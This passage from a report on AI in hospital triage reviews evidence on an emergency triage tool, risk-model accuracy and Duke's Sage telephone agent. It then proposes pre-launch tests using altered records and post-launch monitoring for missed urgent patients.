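| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 min | 292 min |
| Visits, excluding patients who left early | 81,464 | 89,259 |

After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, from about 22,770 to 22,720. The main change was that nurses rated more patients as low urgency. This saves time if those patients had been over-triaged before but is dangerous if some of them were seriously ill, and flow figures don't show which happened.

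The study had no control group, and the earliest "before" period covered the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could explain some of the change. Some of them work for diagnostics companies. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, mostly because the departments saw more patients, so a hospital can benefit financially even if some of the lower triage levels were wrong.

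*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reported the pooled area under the curve of 0.874 mentioned earlier, which also describes risk models. Only four of the 27 studies in the review were similar enough to pool, and they date from 2018 to 2021. In those four, the models scored between 0.860 and 0.894, and conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797.

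The results varied so much that a new hospital could expect anything from about 0.80 to 0.92. Many of the studies did not test their model at another hospital or report whether its predicted risks matched the real ones. A good ranking doesn't guarantee safe decisions, because a hospital still has to choose the risk at which it acts. A model could rank the woman in bed 12 above most other patients and leave her just below that threshold.

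### The Duke telephone agent

Sage, the Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent, made by Ellipsis Health, is closer to the agents this report covers. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, explains that it answers calls to the nurse triage line, collects information from the caller and filters out nonclinical requests, such as scheduling. In the pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%. Sage is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

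These are measures of workload. Yesil points out that fewer calls do not mean safer decisions, and that an automated intake must pick up subtle symptoms such as a low-grade fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy. The reports on the pilot give no figures for urgent symptoms the agent missed or for patient outcomes.

The drop means that about 49 of every 100 calls no longer go straight to a nurse, though some of those callers may reach one after the intake. If the agent failed to recognize an urgent symptom in 1% of the redirected calls, that would be 49 patients for every 10,000 calls. Some symptoms can be easy to miss because they come up in an administrative request. A patient who asks to move an appointment because she is too weak to get out of bed has described a symptom, and an agent that files the call under "scheduling" passes that label on to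 the next person who handles it.

Callers also leave out information. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy fell sharply when members of the public supplied the information. They often gave incomplete details or misread the reply. A telephone agent might do better because it can ask follow-up questions, but a hospital would need to test whether it asks the right ones. Ellipsis Health has announced that it will add triage protocols from another company, Clearstep, to Sage, which could help with this.

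### A test before launch

Before an agent deals with patients, a hospital can test how it handles inherited errors, using a method similar to Jarrett and colleagues' experiment with altered emergency records.

1. Select past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, including some whose diagnosis came late. For breathless patients, look for clots diagnosed over the next 30 days as well as those found in the emergency department.
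2. Cut off each record at the point where the agent would take over. Ask clinicians who don't know the outcome to agree on the right urgency from what was known at that point.
3. Write several versions of each case that differ in one inherited detail.
4. Run each version many times with the tools, instructions and answer format that the agent will use on the ward, since format alone changed the results in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Hold some facts back until the agent asks for them.
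5. Compare the urgency levels between versions of the same case, counting shifts toward less urgent and more urgent care separately.
6. Show the agent's right and wrong recommendations to nurses at random, give some nurses no recommendation, and compare their final decisions.

For a patient like the woman in bed 12, the versions might look like this:

| Change to the record | Triage note | What the agent should do |
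|---|---|---|
| None | "Short of breath, a week in bed after a fall" | Rate her as high-risk |
| Wrong label | The same, plus "CHF flare-up" | Rate her as high-risk |
| Right label | The same, plus "possible clot" | Rate her as high-risk and recommend a scan |
| Irrelevant detail | The same, plus "daughter is parking the car" | Rate her as high-risk |
| Missing fact | "Short of breath" | Ask what she has been doing this week |

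Adding the irrelevant detail shows how much the answers change when any text is added, and rerunning the unchanged note shows how much they vary by chance. A change counts as an effect of the label only if it is larger than both.

The test also needs patients who really did have a flare-up, for whom the label "CHF flare-up" is correct and useful. Without them, an agent that ignored every label would get a perfect score. Suppose that labels cause 12 extra triage errors per 100 patients when they are wrong and prevent 4 per 100 when they are right. The agent would do better with labels than without them only if more than 75% of labels were right. A hospital can estimate from its own records what percentage of its labels are right.

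A small test can miss a serious problem. If a wrong label causes no dangerous change in 100 cases, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no dangerous change. Before it sees any results, the hospital should also decide what result would stop the launch.

### Monitoring after launch

Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. If nurses change only 2% of an agent's recommendations, the agent may be very good or the nurses may have stopped checking. To find out which, a hospital could have nurses record their own triage level for a random sample of patients before they see the agent's. It could then calculate how often nurses changed a correct level to match the agent's incorrect one, the measure used in Chanda and colleagues' study.

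To find patients the agent may have rated too low, the hospital could count those who went home after a low rating and came back within a few days needing admission. This count will miss patients who go to a different hospital or die at home, so the hospital also needs insurance or death records where they are available.

To measure missed deterioration among patients who stay, the hospital could count those who got a low triage rating and then died or went to intensive care within a day. It should also track serious diagnoses that staff made only after the patient reached the ward, because a patient might avoid intensive care and still wait two days for a scan. For each case, reviewers should check both the information the agent received and what it recommended.

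All these events are rare, so one hospital may not notice a real increase. Nurses in Taylor and colleagues' three departments rated 32,300 patients as low urgency in the six months after launch. If one in 1,000 such patients normally deteriorated, the departments would expect about 32 cases. Chance alone could produce anywhere from 21 to 43, so a rise of a third could go unnoticed for months.

Pooling data from several hospitals would help, as long as they record which version of the agent each patient had. A new model can respond differently to the same label, so hospitals would also need to repeat the test before each update. A national consortium led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute plans to test and monitor agents in cardiovascular care, with funding from the US health research agency ARPA-H.
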